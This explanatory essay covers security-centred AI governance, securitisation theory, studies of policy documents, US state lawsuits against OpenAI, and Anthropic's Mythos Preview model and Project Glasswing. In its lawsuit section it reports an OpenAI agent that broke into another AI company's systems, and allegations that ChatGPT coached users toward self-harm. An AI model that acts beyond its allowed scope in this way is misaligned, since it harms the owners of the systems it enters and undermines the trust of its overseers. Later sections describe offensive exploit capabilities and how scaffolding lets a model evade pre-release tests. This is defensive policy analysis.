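# Security-centred AI governance and the institutions that gain influence from it

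## What does it mean for AI governance to centre on security?

AI governance is the set of laws, standards, agreements and institutions through which governments, and to some extent companies, steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Early efforts dealt mostly with the technology itself. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, issued principles for AI, and all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. The European Union's AI Act, which the European Parliament passed in March 2024, sets stricter requirements for riskier applications and bans a few, such as social scoring. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) surveys these efforts, and most of what it lists concerns how well a system works, how fair it is to people and what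 its owner uses it for.

Since about 2023, governments have increasingly treated frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, as a security matter, and this shift became much faster in 2025 and 2026. Officials now ask who can use a capability, against whom, and which state controls it. Several research groups have tried to measure the change from official texts. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), for example, compares the United States, the EU and China.

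Technology-centred governance sets rules for an AI system's properties and uses, such as accuracy, fairness, transparency and intended purpose. Security-centred governance sets rules on threats, dangerous capabilities and access to protect a state or population. The two approaches differ on four questions.

| Question | Technology-centred | Security-centred |
|---|---|---|
| What does the rule attach to? | A system's properties and intended use | A capability, the people who can reach it, or the hardware behind it |
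| Whom does it protect? | Users and the people a system affects, such as patients or job applicants | A state, its infrastructure and its population |
| Who decides? | Regulators, standards bodies, courts | Security, defence and export-control agencies |
| How open is the decision? | Published criteria, with reasons and appeals | Often partly classified, with little room for appeal |

These are tendencies, and many real rules mix them. It has also proved hard to decide what a security rule should apply to. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", which extended export controls on hardware and defined frontier AI by training compute (the amount of calculation that goes into making a model) and chip performance. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) objects that compute is a proxy for a harm that US policy has never durably defined. The paper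 proposes a definition based on intent, demonstrated capability and the laws of war. This would relate more directly to the harm, but officials would find it harder to apply because intent is much harder to assess than the number of chips.

The word "security" in a rule's title is a poor guide to the kind of governance the rule belongs to. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), a scoring scheme for AI policies, lists export controls and defence against state-sponsored cyberattacks under "national security", and testing, incident reports, human oversight and outside audits under "safety and security". So a compulsory test can belong to either kind of governance, depending on what the testers look for and who gets the results.

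### One model under two sets of rules

Suppose a company builds a general-purpose model to write and explain text and code, and the model turns out to be very good at finding flaws in other people's software. Models with this skill already exist. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites analysis suggesting that AI systems have begun to discover and exploit new vulnerabilities without explicit training for the task. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the scientists behind that year's International AI Safety Report found this ability particularly alarming.

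A product regulator looks for a defect, such as a model that provides a working cyberattack to anyone who asks, or documentation that omits this ability. The regulator can require the company to test for the problem, disclose it, report incidents and train the model to refuse certain requests, while the model stays on sale. This protects customers and anyone an attack might hurt. The criteria are public, and the company can contest the finding. But it is difficult to treat the ability as a defect because the model has not malfunctioned. It does what its user asks, and a bank's engineers want the same ability so that they can patch the bank's systems.

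A security agency asks who should have access to a model's capabilities. It might restrict the model to vetted defenders, require a licence before foreigners can use it, ask to examine it before release, or insist on stronger protection for its weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy. These measures are meant to protect the state and its infrastructure. The agency may keep its threshold secret, as under the US executive order of June 2026, which relies on a classified process to identify models with dangerous cyber capabilities.

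There is a fairly strong case for looking at people as well as products, because the same capability can do very different damage depending on who uses it and where. Gekker and colleagues point to the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack, in which a leaked capability caused worldwide disruption because of North Korea's aims, the design of the British health service's computer systems and the maturity of Bitcoin. Inspecting the leaked code alone would not have revealed any of these factors. But a security agency that has restricted access to a model may have nothing to offer the model's ordinary customers, so somebody still has to treat the model as a product if it also writes sloppy code for thousands of firms.

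### Safety and security

AI safety means preventing harm from a system's own failures, while AI security means protection against adversaries and threats to the state. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) illustrates the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may garble the message, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message, which Bob recomputes to detect accidental changes. The checksum does not protect against Eve, who alters the message on purpose and computes a new checksum to match. To detect Eve's changes, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key. Safety and security therefore require different tools, and a system can have one without the other. A self-driving car may drive well in normal conditions but be open to hackers, and a medical system may guard its data perfectly but give biased advice.

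Safety and security also depend on each other. An attacker who hijacks a car can crash it, which is why Qi and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, describe security as often a precondition for safety. Safety flaws can also weaken security, since a model that relies too readily on its inputs gives attackers a way in. The two aims sometimes conflict, because openness about how a model works helps engineers debug it but may also help attackers.

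A further confusion matters more for governance. Gekker and colleagues note that "AI security" can mean either protecting AI systems from attack or the consequences of advanced AI for national security. Lin and colleagues define security in the narrower way, as a property of the AI system. By that definition, the flaw-finding model could be quite secure, since nobody has stolen it or tampered with it and it works as designed. But a hostile intelligence service with an ordinary account could still endanger national security by using the model against a power grid.

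Britain's AI testing body shows how the categories overlap. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a criminal misuse team with the Home Office and a partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory. The institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech", though Kyle also said its work "won't change". Ten days later he told Parliament that risks might come from the models themselves as well as malicious users (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The institute also houses the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report 2026, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*.

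One institution can work on both safety and security because both begin with skilled people getting access to a model and probing what it can do. A measurement of how well the model finds software flaws is useful to a developer worried about accidents and to an agency worried about attacks. Staff and attention limit how much one institution can do, since safety and security often need different expertise and methods, as Qi and colleagues observe. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* interpreted the defence partnership as a move towards using frontier AI inside the military and security services. That goes further than the announcement, which described a partnership to assess risks, but the decision to leave bias to others did publicly narrow the UK institute's scope.

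### How an issue becomes a security issue

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the standard account of such changes in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the central book of the Copenhagen School. In their theory, securitisation is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat that justifies exceptional measures, such as secrecy or decisions that skip the normal procedure. A securitising actor, such as a minister, declares that something threatens the survival of a referent object, the thing to be protected, which is usually the nation. If an audience accepts the claim, the actor has more freedom to take these measures. The theory treats the declaration as a speech act, a statement that itself performs an action, and E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* compares it to placing a bet or naming a ship.

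The minister might tell the legislature that hostile states will use the flaw-finding model to shut down hospitals, and ask for power to block its release. If the legislature agrees, the minister has securitised the model. If it replies that the existing product rules are enough, the minister has only made what the theory calls a securitising move.

The theory is weakest in its account of the audience. *'Securitization' revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016) reports that the founders said little about who the audience is or how a researcher could tell that it had agreed. There may also be several audiences. In 2003 Tony Blair failed to persuade the public to support the invasion of Iraq but won the vote in Parliament, which was the approval he needed. This problem matters for AI because the people who have to agree to a classified threshold or a licensing rule may be a few officials,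 allied governments and company executives. Some later scholars also reject the sharp line between normal and exceptional politics, and study routine practices and instruments alongside speeches. Their version probably fits AI better, because much security policy takes the form of testing agreements and licence applications.

Securitisation theory describes how people treat an issue and does not settle whether the danger is real. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) explain in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* that a successful securitisation shows only that the portrayal of a threat persuaded people. Americans largely accepted the false claim that Saddam Hussein held usable weapons of mass destruction, but a portrayal can also persuade people because it is accurate. The fact that governments have securitised AI therefore does not show that they are exaggerating the danger, though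 critics sometimes use it to argue that they are.

### Threats, risks and ordinary politics

AI can be treated as a security matter without resorting to emergency powers. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells adapt a scheme from climate policy research that distinguishes three ways of framing an issue. Threat-based framing presents a direct harm to something valued, names or implies an adversary, and justifies exceptional measures in the name of survival. Risk-based framing describes conditions that could lead to harm and calls for precaution, safety margins and resilience, mostly through familiar kinds of regulation. Ordinary politics treats the issue as one good to trade off against others.

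An official who treats an AI model that finds software flaws as a threat says that a rival state is about to use it and that access must stop now. An official who treats the same model as a risk calls for tests and a staged release, because attacks might increase. In ordinary politics, a legislature would ask how much a restriction would hinder the engineers who repair software, and what it would achieve.

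The study found both security framings inside the US government. The National Security Commission on AI, which advised the president and Congress, wrote in 2019 mainly about adversaries and military responses, whereas President Biden's 2023 executive order dealt mainly with risk and regulation. The sample was 25 texts, so it illustrates the distinction but is weaker evidence of a pattern. According to the study, only some rules need securitisation. A duty on developers to report how they trained a large model and how it performed in tests resembles ordinary practice in aviation or pharmaceuticals, but a regime in which the state registers, monitors and controls every system above a certain capability would probably need people to accept AI as a security threat first.

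Describing AI as a threat lets governments bypass normal decision-making and divert resources from other priorities, while describing it as a risk can make insecurity feel permanent. Security language does not always produce stricter rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that when policymakers equate national security with leadership in AI, they turn open policy choices into questions of national survival, and regulation itself starts to look like the danger.

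Security framing can also seek to protect something larger than a nation. Macrosecuritisation presents a danger as a threat to a much larger group, which in the case of AI is humanity, and treats narrower security concerns as subordinate to it. The Center for AI Safety, a US research organisation, did this in 2023 with a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, Buzan and Wæver (2009) recall the Copenhagen School's view that states and similar groups easily cast each other as threats, but that it is harder to find an audience for appeals on behalf of the whole world.

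National and global protection can still coincide. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a US rule that makes companies guard their model weights against China. The motive is rivalry, but the same safeguards keep out criminals and terrorists. They add that states gave up biological weapons programmes for national reasons before they negotiated a convention against such weapons. National and global protection diverge when a state wants the dangerous capability for itself. A government that keeps the flaw-finding model away from the public and then uses it to attack its rivals protects its own networks but makes everyone else's less safe.

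### More security in regulation

Security concerns shape AI policy, but regulation has also become a tool of security policy. Political scientists call this the regulatory security state. Governments that once provided security with their own soldiers and agencies now pursue part of it by writing rules for private companies, because the companies own the relevant technology. Daniel Mügge (2023) accepts this account but argues in *The securitization of the EU’s digital tech regulation* that it is incomplete, because there is "more security in regulation" as well as more regulation in security.

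In his account, security enters technology rules by two routes. A government may want to use a technology for security, as when police want facial recognition, and write the rules to allow it. Or it may come to see a technology as a vulnerability, as with software that runs an energy grid, and the rules for that sector then become security rules. AI is unusually exposed to both because it has so many uses and nobody knows what the next ones will be. When in doubt, officials lean towards treating an application as security-relevant.

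Mügge argues that centring AI governance on security shifts power. Officials who cannot judge what AI will be capable of depend on the companies that build it, and those companies can sell governments things they do not need or press for superfluous rules. The EU has long influenced other countries' rules because their firms want to sell in its market. When security comes first, this influence depends less on market size and more on military and cyber capabilities. Mügge expected NATO to gain a say over questions the European Commission once handled largely alone. But the Commission also gains power relative to the EU's member states, because it controls trade and product rules, which become instruments of security.

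Writing in 2022, when the AI Act was still a proposal, he called the contest undecided. Later work on related policies supports part of the argument. *How EU industrial policy got its groove back* (2026) traces how the Commission used security arguments to deepen its role in four areas, including semiconductors, but also finds that tight budgets and divided member states held the Commission back.

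### Overlapping institutions and the sources of influence

No single body oversees all this. In 2023 three founders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, proposed an international agency for superintelligence modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, and the UN secretary-general supported the idea. The Carnegie Endowment reported that the search for a single institution had faded within a year. It expected a regime complex instead, a set of overlapping institutions that govern one subject with none in charge of the others. Climate policy already works this way, through treaties, a scientific panel, development banks, funds and networks of cities.

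The arrangement lets different bodies take on different tasks and small groups of states move ahead when a universal body cannot, without waiting for a treaty. It also leaves gaps and duplication, and it encourages forum shopping, in which a government takes an issue to the institution most likely to give the result it wants. A state that calls the flaw-finding model a trade matter, a safety matter or a threat to its alliance is also choosing who will take part in discussions about it, and a security label usually limits them to fewer people.

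Which institutions gain from a focus on security depends on their access to models and information, their power to impose penalties, their expertise and their money. Access comes first in any security regime, since a body that learns of a capability from news reports can do little about it. Companies hold the models, while governments hold the classified intelligence about attackers. Penalties include fines, refused licences and closed markets. Expertise and money determine whether an institution can use the access it has. Mügge notes that even the US defence department contracts out most of its AI work. Gekker and colleagues estimate that protecting a laboratory against the best-funded states would take at least five years and the active support of national security agencies. That estimate deserves some caution, because three of them work for Irregular, a firm that sells security testing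 to AI laboratories and governments, and they disclose that the public-private partnerships they recommend could expand its market.

The remaining source of influence is acceptance by states, which means that governments recognise an institution's authority and act on its decisions. An institution's sources of influence can differ greatly in strength. For example, UNESCO won the agreement of 193 governments for its recommendation on AI ethics, but it cannot fine a company or demand to see a model.

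## How far has AI governance moved towards security?

Four research groups have studied official documents to find out what governments and international bodies want from AI rules. Their results indicate that in the EU and the United States, strategies about national capacity and leadership have replaced texts about ethics and trust, but the evidence that security has become the main concern is fairly weak. None of the groups studied documents from 2026, when the US government adopted some of its strongest measures.

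### Has the language of security grown?

Ramich, Potemkina and Demina (2026), in *Competition of regulatory paradigms in the field of AI*, make the most direct case that AI governance is moving towards security. They contrast a liberal model, which the US and the EU promote in different versions, with a state-centric model that China promotes. They argue that rivalry is pushing all three powers towards sovereignty and national security, and away from ethics, human rights and market regulation. To test this, they selected official documents from 2017 to 2025, chose keywords by hand and counted how often each appears.

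Their best series comes from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, which published a report on the UN's AI activities three years in a row.

| Term | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | Growth, 2022–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 82 | 132 | 191 | 2.3 times |
| Human rights | 205 | 228 | 259 | 1.3 times |
| Ethical | 56 | 100 | 159 | 2.8 times |
| SDGs (the UN's Sustainable Development Goals) | 1,049 | 1,539 | 2,131 | 2.0 times |

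The ratio of mentions of "security" to mentions of "human rights" rose from 0.40 in 2022 to 0.58 in 2023 and 0.74 in 2024. Both counts rose, but mentions of "security" grew by a larger percentage.

The reports probably also became much longer, which would raise the count of almost any word. They mention the development goals throughout, so the number of those mentions is a rough measure of length. For every 100 mentions of the goals, mentions of "security" rose from 7.8 to 9.0, while mentions of "human rights" fell from 19.5 to 12.2. Most of the change in the ratio therefore comes from the relative decline of "human rights". "Ethical" rose from 5.3 to 7.5, faster than "security", which is hard to reconcile with a move away from ethics. Measuring length by the word "development" instead gives the same pattern.

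"Security" also has meanings unrelated to attackers or rival states. UN agencies work on food security, and a project that uses AI to forecast harvests could add to the count. Ramich and colleagues say they checked their keywords for relevance but do not report whether they excluded phrases like "food security". Counting "national security" would have been a better test, but they did that only for the Chinese documents.

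The gap is much wider in the 2025 figures, with 135 mentions of "security" and 7 of "human rights", but these come from *AI Standards for Global Impact*, an ITU report on technical standards, rather than from the yearly series. That report never mentions the development goals, which appear 2,131 times in the 2024 report. Engineers who write standards often use "security" to mean protection against tampering, whoever the attacker is. The researchers also describe the 135 as mentions of "safety/security", so the figure may combine two words with different meanings. A second ITU report from 2025, on AI governance, mentions "security" 24 times and "human rights" 16 times. That ratio of 1.5 is still double the 2024 ratio, but this report is also a different kind of document from those in the yearly series.

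In their counts for the OECD, the ratio of "security" to "human rights" depends heavily on the text chosen. In three OECD documents from 2025, it is 0.33, 0.89 and 2.5. The closest to a like-for-like comparison is between the OECD's AI principles as it presented them in 2019 and the 2025 text of the recommendation that contains them. Between those two, the ratio hardly changed, from 0.92 to 0.89.

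The counts from national documents have the same weakness, because they compare different kinds of text. In the EU texts, "trustworthy" falls from 127 mentions in 2019 to 5 and 7 in two documents from 2025, but the 2019 text is a set of ethics guidelines and the later ones are an action plan and a strategy for applying AI. In the US texts, "privacy" falls from 86 mentions in the 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights to 3 in a 2025 action plan called "Winning the Race". The EU and US tables have no row for "security". In the Chinese documents, which also differ in kind, "national security" drops from 8 mentions in 2017 to 1 in 2025, the opposite of what the argument predicts.

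The national figures still have some value as evidence, because a government chooses what kind of document to publish. An administration that issues a plan for winning a race, where its predecessor issued a bill of rights, has changed its priorities. But the new documents stress innovation, leadership and, in Europe, technological sovereignty, a term that goes from no mentions in 2018 and 2019 to ten across the two texts from 2025. These aims can lead to security-centred rules, such as limits on who may buy advanced chips, but they can also lead to subsidies for data centres, which restrict nobody's access.

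### What do governments mean by safety?

A count cannot show what a word means to the people who use it. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Ruiyi Guo and Bodong Zhang approached this problem by looking at the company that words keep. They collected laws, executive orders and strategies from the EU, the US and China, dating from 2023 to 2025, and moved a window of 15 words along each text. They then scored pairs of words by how often both fell inside the same window:

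$$\text{score}(x,y)=\frac{\log_2\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}}{-\log_2 P(x,y)}$$

Here $P(x)$ is the share of windows that contain word $x$, and $P(x,y)$ is the share that contain both words. A score of 0 means the words appear together as often as expected by chance, and a score of 1 means they always appear together. Suppose "safety" and "health" each occur in 1% of windows. They would appear together in 0.01% of windows by chance. If they appear together in 0.5%, the score is about 0.74.

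In the EU texts, the word closest to "safety" is "health", with a score of 0.52. In the US texts it is "robustness" (0.38), meaning how well a system holds up under stress, and in the Chinese texts it is "stability" (0.24). Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments apply the word "safety" to different things. The EU treats AI as a product to certify, the US treats it as a system to optimise, and China treats it as infrastructure that must not disturb social order.

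These results vary widely in strength. The EU result is solid, since "health" occurs in 975 windows of the EU texts and shares 715 of them with "safety". "Robustness" occurs in only 15 windows of the US texts. Because the window moves one word at a time, a single use of a word falls into about 15 windows, so the main US finding probably rests on one sentence. The formula gives high scores to rare words that happen to appear near "safety". "Harm" shares ten times as many windows with "safety" as "robustness" does, but scores only 0.18 because it also appears in many windows without "safety". The Chinese result is stronger than the US one but weaker than the EU one, since "stability" occurs in 135 windows, or roughly nine uses.

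The wider pattern is more useful than the nearest neighbour for judging a shift towards security. The most influential terms in the EU network, meaning those with links to other well-connected terms, include "conformity assessment" and "notified body", the outside organisation that certifies a product. In the US network they include education, employment and finance. These are the concerns of technology-centred governance. The twenty closest neighbours of "safety" include no word for "threat" in the US texts, one in the EU texts and two in the Chinese texts.

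China is harder to assess because its official texts use one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, so a move from one to the other cannot be measured from their vocabulary. A rule about *anquan* might deal with a faulty model, a foreign attack or a politically unwelcome answer. In this network of terms, *anquan* connects technical terms such as "model" and "data" with terms for society and governance, and its neighbouring terms include those for testing, grading and filing with the authorities. Chinese AI governance may have had security near its centre from the start.

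The research also gives only one snapshot of each government, so it cannot show a trend. The US documents predate the measures of 2026, and the one Guo and Zhang name is President Biden's executive order of October 2023. A map of US policy that included the classified thresholds of June 2026 might look very different.

### Threats and risks side by side

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied framing by assigning 30 codes, such as "adversary" or "regulation", to passages in 25 US texts from government, technical organisations and the press. The most frequent codes were "security", with 1,367 uses, and "risk", with 1,135. "Threat" had 383 uses and "adversary" had 255.

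The codes also show how much the National Security Commission on AI and the Biden White House differed. In the commission's 2019 report, 10.7% of codings concern militarisation and 3.3% concern regulation, compared with 1.6% and 20.3% in Biden's 2023 order. The commission also referred to China 696 times. Across the collection, "regulation" occurs with "risk" 66 times and with "threat" only 7 times, which supports the idea that officials who think in terms of risk tend to favour ordinary rules.

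The high count for "security" is weak evidence of how much of US policy is about security. The researchers searched government websites for documents that linked AI to national security, technological risks or emerging threats, so the texts they chose were likely to contain this language. Even so, two of the 25 documents used neither framing. One was a State Department statement from September 2024, which mentioned no adversary and nothing in need of protection.

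Most of the threat-based government texts date from Donald Trump's first presidency, and risk-based texts became more common under Biden. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call this pattern inconclusive, partly because one of Trump's own orders, on the government's use of trustworthy AI, leans towards the risk-based approach. If the pattern holds, US policy began the period with strong language of rivalry, softened it, and returned to it after the collection ends in 2024, so it did not move steadily towards security.

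They also found that framing depends on which institution is writing. This suggests that a government can change its framing without changing anyone's mind, by giving the subject to a different agency. Following which institutions hold authority is therefore at least as important as following what they write.

### Fragmentation or convergence?

Two of these studies describe AI governance as increasingly fragmented. Ramich and colleagues see rival models competing inside the OECD and the ITU, where China's influence has grown, while Guo and Zhang describe governments as unable to coordinate because they are regulating different things. The AI & Geopolitics Project (AIxGEO) at Cambridge reached nearly the opposite conclusion from a much larger collection of texts.

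*Moving beyond competition*, the first report by Turobov, Coyle and Harding, covered 714 documents from 2016 to March 2024: 63 from the UN, 145 from NATO, 143 from the World Trade Organization and 363 from the OECD. *Pragmatic pluralism* (2025), their second, added 327 from 2015 to 2024. These came from APEC, a forum of Pacific economies (72), ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states (85), the African Union (99) and the G20 group of large economies (71). The team used a language model to identify themes, checked quotations by hand and mapped how the themes connect.

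The two reports cover 1,041 documents in total. The July post *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turobov, 2026) attributes these to nine international bodies but names only eight. Eight is correct, because the four bodies in each report account for every document. The error does not affect the argument.

According to Turobov and colleagues, all four bodies in the second report prioritise the same ten themes, including the digital economy, education and skills, gender equality, work and climate. Security is not one of the ten, though it appears elsewhere in the project's work. NATO's documents describe fierce technological competition, and the first report recommends cybersecurity as one of five fields for cooperation. But up to 2024, bodies that include most of the world's governments treated AI mainly as a question of development. The supposed shift towards security may therefore be largely limited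 to a few powerful states and their allies.

Turobov argues that the bodies agree on what rules should achieve and differ only in their methods. His main example is transparency. APEC economies rely on officials who authorise the use of AI in decisions, while ASEAN wants people to know when AI affects a decision about them. The African Union asks for explanations that make sense in a local setting, and the G20 asks its members to follow common principles. In his view, all four approaches let people examine, contest and correct decisions. He calls this functional equivalence and concludes that countries can cooperate without adopting identical rules.

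There are reasons to discount this finding somewhat. AIxGEO describes its mission as challenging the "prevailing narrative" of an AI arms race, so its researchers found what they hoped to find. Themes as broad as "digital transformation" fit almost any policy document, which makes agreement easy to find. More importantly, the evidence for equivalence is what the documents promise. A document may require that a person be told an AI system rejected her loan application, but she can contest the decision only if somebody has the power to reverse it, and the requirement does not show that anyone does. Arab News' *AI's shadow global governance*, a commentary on groups of similar AI policies, offers some independent support for the finding. It reports that Spain's thinking resembles that of Latin American governments, and that the World Bank's approach has much in common with those of many developing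 countries.

The findings of fragmentation and convergence can both be correct, because the studies look at different levels. Governments can share the aim of safe AI while one requires a certificate, another relies on each industry's agencies and a third makes companies register with the state. Guo and Zhang accept that the vocabulary has converged, and Turobov accepts that the methods have not. The studies also use different sources. Consensus bodies publish what all their members can sign, which favours common aims, whereas national laws must specify who does what.

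Guo and Zhang disagree with Turobov about whether different methods prevent cooperation. They believe that aligning the methods is prohibitively costly, while he believes that governments can accept each other's methods as good enough. A case in which one regulator accepted another's examination of a model in place of its own would test these views, but neither project studied one. Turobov is probably closer to the truth about ordinary product rules, since governments already accept foreign tests for many kinds of goods. His argument is weaker for security, because two states may both want to keep dangerous capabilities away from their adversaries, and this will divide them if each regards the other as the adversary.

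### Consumer protection in the US states

Research on policy texts also gives a strategy the same weight as a law that carries penalties. Laws and lawsuits are therefore a useful check, and in the United States many of them still follow the technology-centred model. In December 2025 President Trump tried to discourage the states from regulating AI. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) reports that six months later they were regulating it more and more, while Congress had stalled. Their legislation dealt with how chatbots treat children, how employers use AI and what developers must do to prevent a catastrophe. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026) describes the same trend and interest from both parties, although CCIA represents technology companies, which have a reason to stress the burden of state rules.

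The states have also changed course. Levy reports that lawmakers gave up on broader bills, including efforts to hold developers responsible for biased systems, after governors vetoed or blocked them as too hard on the industry, and that the new bills are narrower. Technology-centred governance has therefore survived in the states, but it now puts less emphasis on fairness, one of its original concerns, and also aims to prevent catastrophe.

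Congress could still override much of this. A draft bill in June 2026 would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). It would also have extended a federal law on sharing information about cyberattacks until 2035. After the November elections, Smith expected the patchwork of state laws to continue but thought a federal standard possible (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026).

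State attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, can act against AI companies under existing laws. On 1 June 2026 the Florida Attorney General (2026) filed a complaint against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The complaint is based on consumer protection, product liability and the general law of civil wrongs, according to State AG Report's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. The state alleges that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe while concealing risks to minors and other users, and collected data from children under 13 without verifiable parental consent.

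At least eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports their allegations that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to harm themselves or others. The states still have to prove these claims, and some may concern versions of ChatGPT from before August, when OpenAI introduced stronger protections for teenagers. OpenAI says it has built safeguards for children and will keep improving them.

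The October suits also cover an incident that a security agency would consider part of its remit. In July an OpenAI agent broke into another AI company's systems. On 3 August the attorneys general of Iowa and 14 other states wrote to Altman about it. In a statement on the letter, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) said that OpenAI may have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws, and asked the company to stop the tests that led to the hacking until it could run them responsibly. The October complaints accuse OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety testing, and Idaho's mentions a "plausible threat of civilizational collapse".

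That is the language of securitisation, but the states are following an ordinary legal procedure. They seek to protect consumers, they accuse the company in public, and a judge will decide after hearing its defence. State officials have no intelligence service and cannot license exports, so they use the powers they have, which can be considerable. Fortune notes that in August Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over harm to children, and promised stronger protections on Facebook and Instagram. The August letter also asked OpenAI to preserve its documents on the break-in and to protect whistleblowers. If the suits go ahead, the states can use the courts to demand internal records, which would give them some of the access that security agencies seek through testing agreements.

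## Why does unpredictability push regulators towards security?

A lawsuit gives a state access to a company's records only after something has gone wrong. Product rules should prevent the harm, so a regulator needs to know what a product is for and how it can fail. The maker of software that reads chest X-rays can state the software's purpose, measure how often it misses a tumour, and warn hospitals that the maker has not tested the software on children. The regulator can then check these claims.

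The maker of a general-purpose model cannot fully list its purposes. Training improves many abilities at once, including some that nobody asked for, and the developer finds out which ones by testing the model. The regulator therefore has to ask what the model can do, whoever uses it and for whatever reason. The regulator could set a capability threshold, a level of ability at which extra duties begin. A threshold requires tests, preferably before release, because afterwards people may already be using the ability. If a model crosses the threshold, the regulator may also want to limit who can use it.

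None of this has to involve a security agency. It becomes a security matter when testers find an ability that an enemy would want, as they did in 2026 with Anthropic's Mythos models.

### Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It had not trained the model specifically to attack software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) attributes the model's skill at attacking software to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision. The same improvements made the model better at repairing software, so developing one skill without the other would probably have been hard.

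Anthropic's models abruptly became better at exploiting software flaws. In one experiment, the company's staff asked models to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to take control. The company's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 exploits. A month earlier, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Any plans a regulator had based on that statement would soon have been out of date.

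Another of the company's tests illustrates how a capability threshold could work. It covers roughly a thousand open-source projects and grades the damage a model can do on five levels, from a simple crash to complete control of a program. Opus 4.6 reached the third level once. Mythos Preview reached the fifth on ten fully patched programs. A rule that began at level five would have covered Mythos Preview but not Opus 4.6, regardless of what either model was intended for.

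Mythos Preview also found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, and the search that found it cost less than $20,000. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning. This may be the most worrying result for governments, because attacks of this quality used to require rare expertise.

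Anthropic itself imposed the first restrictions on Mythos Preview, which it did not plan to release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use to find and repair flaws before similar models spread. OpenAI was preparing a similar model for a small set of companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). By October, Anthropic had replaced the single group of partners with three tiers of access, for which security professionals can apply.

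The British defence think tank RUSI notes in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages as early as 2019 because it feared disinformation. RUSI accepts that there are reasonable arguments for tiered access, but asks who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what an applicant can do after a refusal. These questions apply to companies as much as to governments.

### What did the US government learn?

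US officials heard about the model's abilities from Anthropic. Intelligence agencies then tried the model on their own systems. On 11 June Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, told a Senate banking hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He attributed this account to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command.

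*Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) gives a narrower account from an anonymous official. The official confirmed a joint test under Project Glasswing and said that the model identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, though this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic both declined to comment. On the public evidence, the official's version is the safer one to rely on. The result is still remarkable, because the US government protects these systems more carefully than almost any others.

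Some experts thought officials were overstating the threat from this particular model. The same Associated Press story describes a letter in which more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They wanted the government to lift a 12 June export-control directive against Anthropic's newest models, and many of them regularly used other models, including open-source ones, for security work. Their argument is strong against restricting one company, since attackers can use other models. It is weaker against thresholds in general, because if several models have the same dangerous ability, there is more reason for a rule that covers all of them.

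### What can a pre-release test miss?

A test can show that a model has an ability, but a failed test doesn't show that the model lacks it, because another attempt might bring it out. What a model can do depends heavily on scaffolding, the software that lets a model run programs, use tools and keep track of a long task. RUSI cites a case from late 2025 in which a Chinese state-sponsored group automated most of an operation against about thirty targets. By Anthropic's account, the group used a commercially available model with its own scaffolding. Testing the model without that scaffolding could easily have underestimated what the group would achieve.

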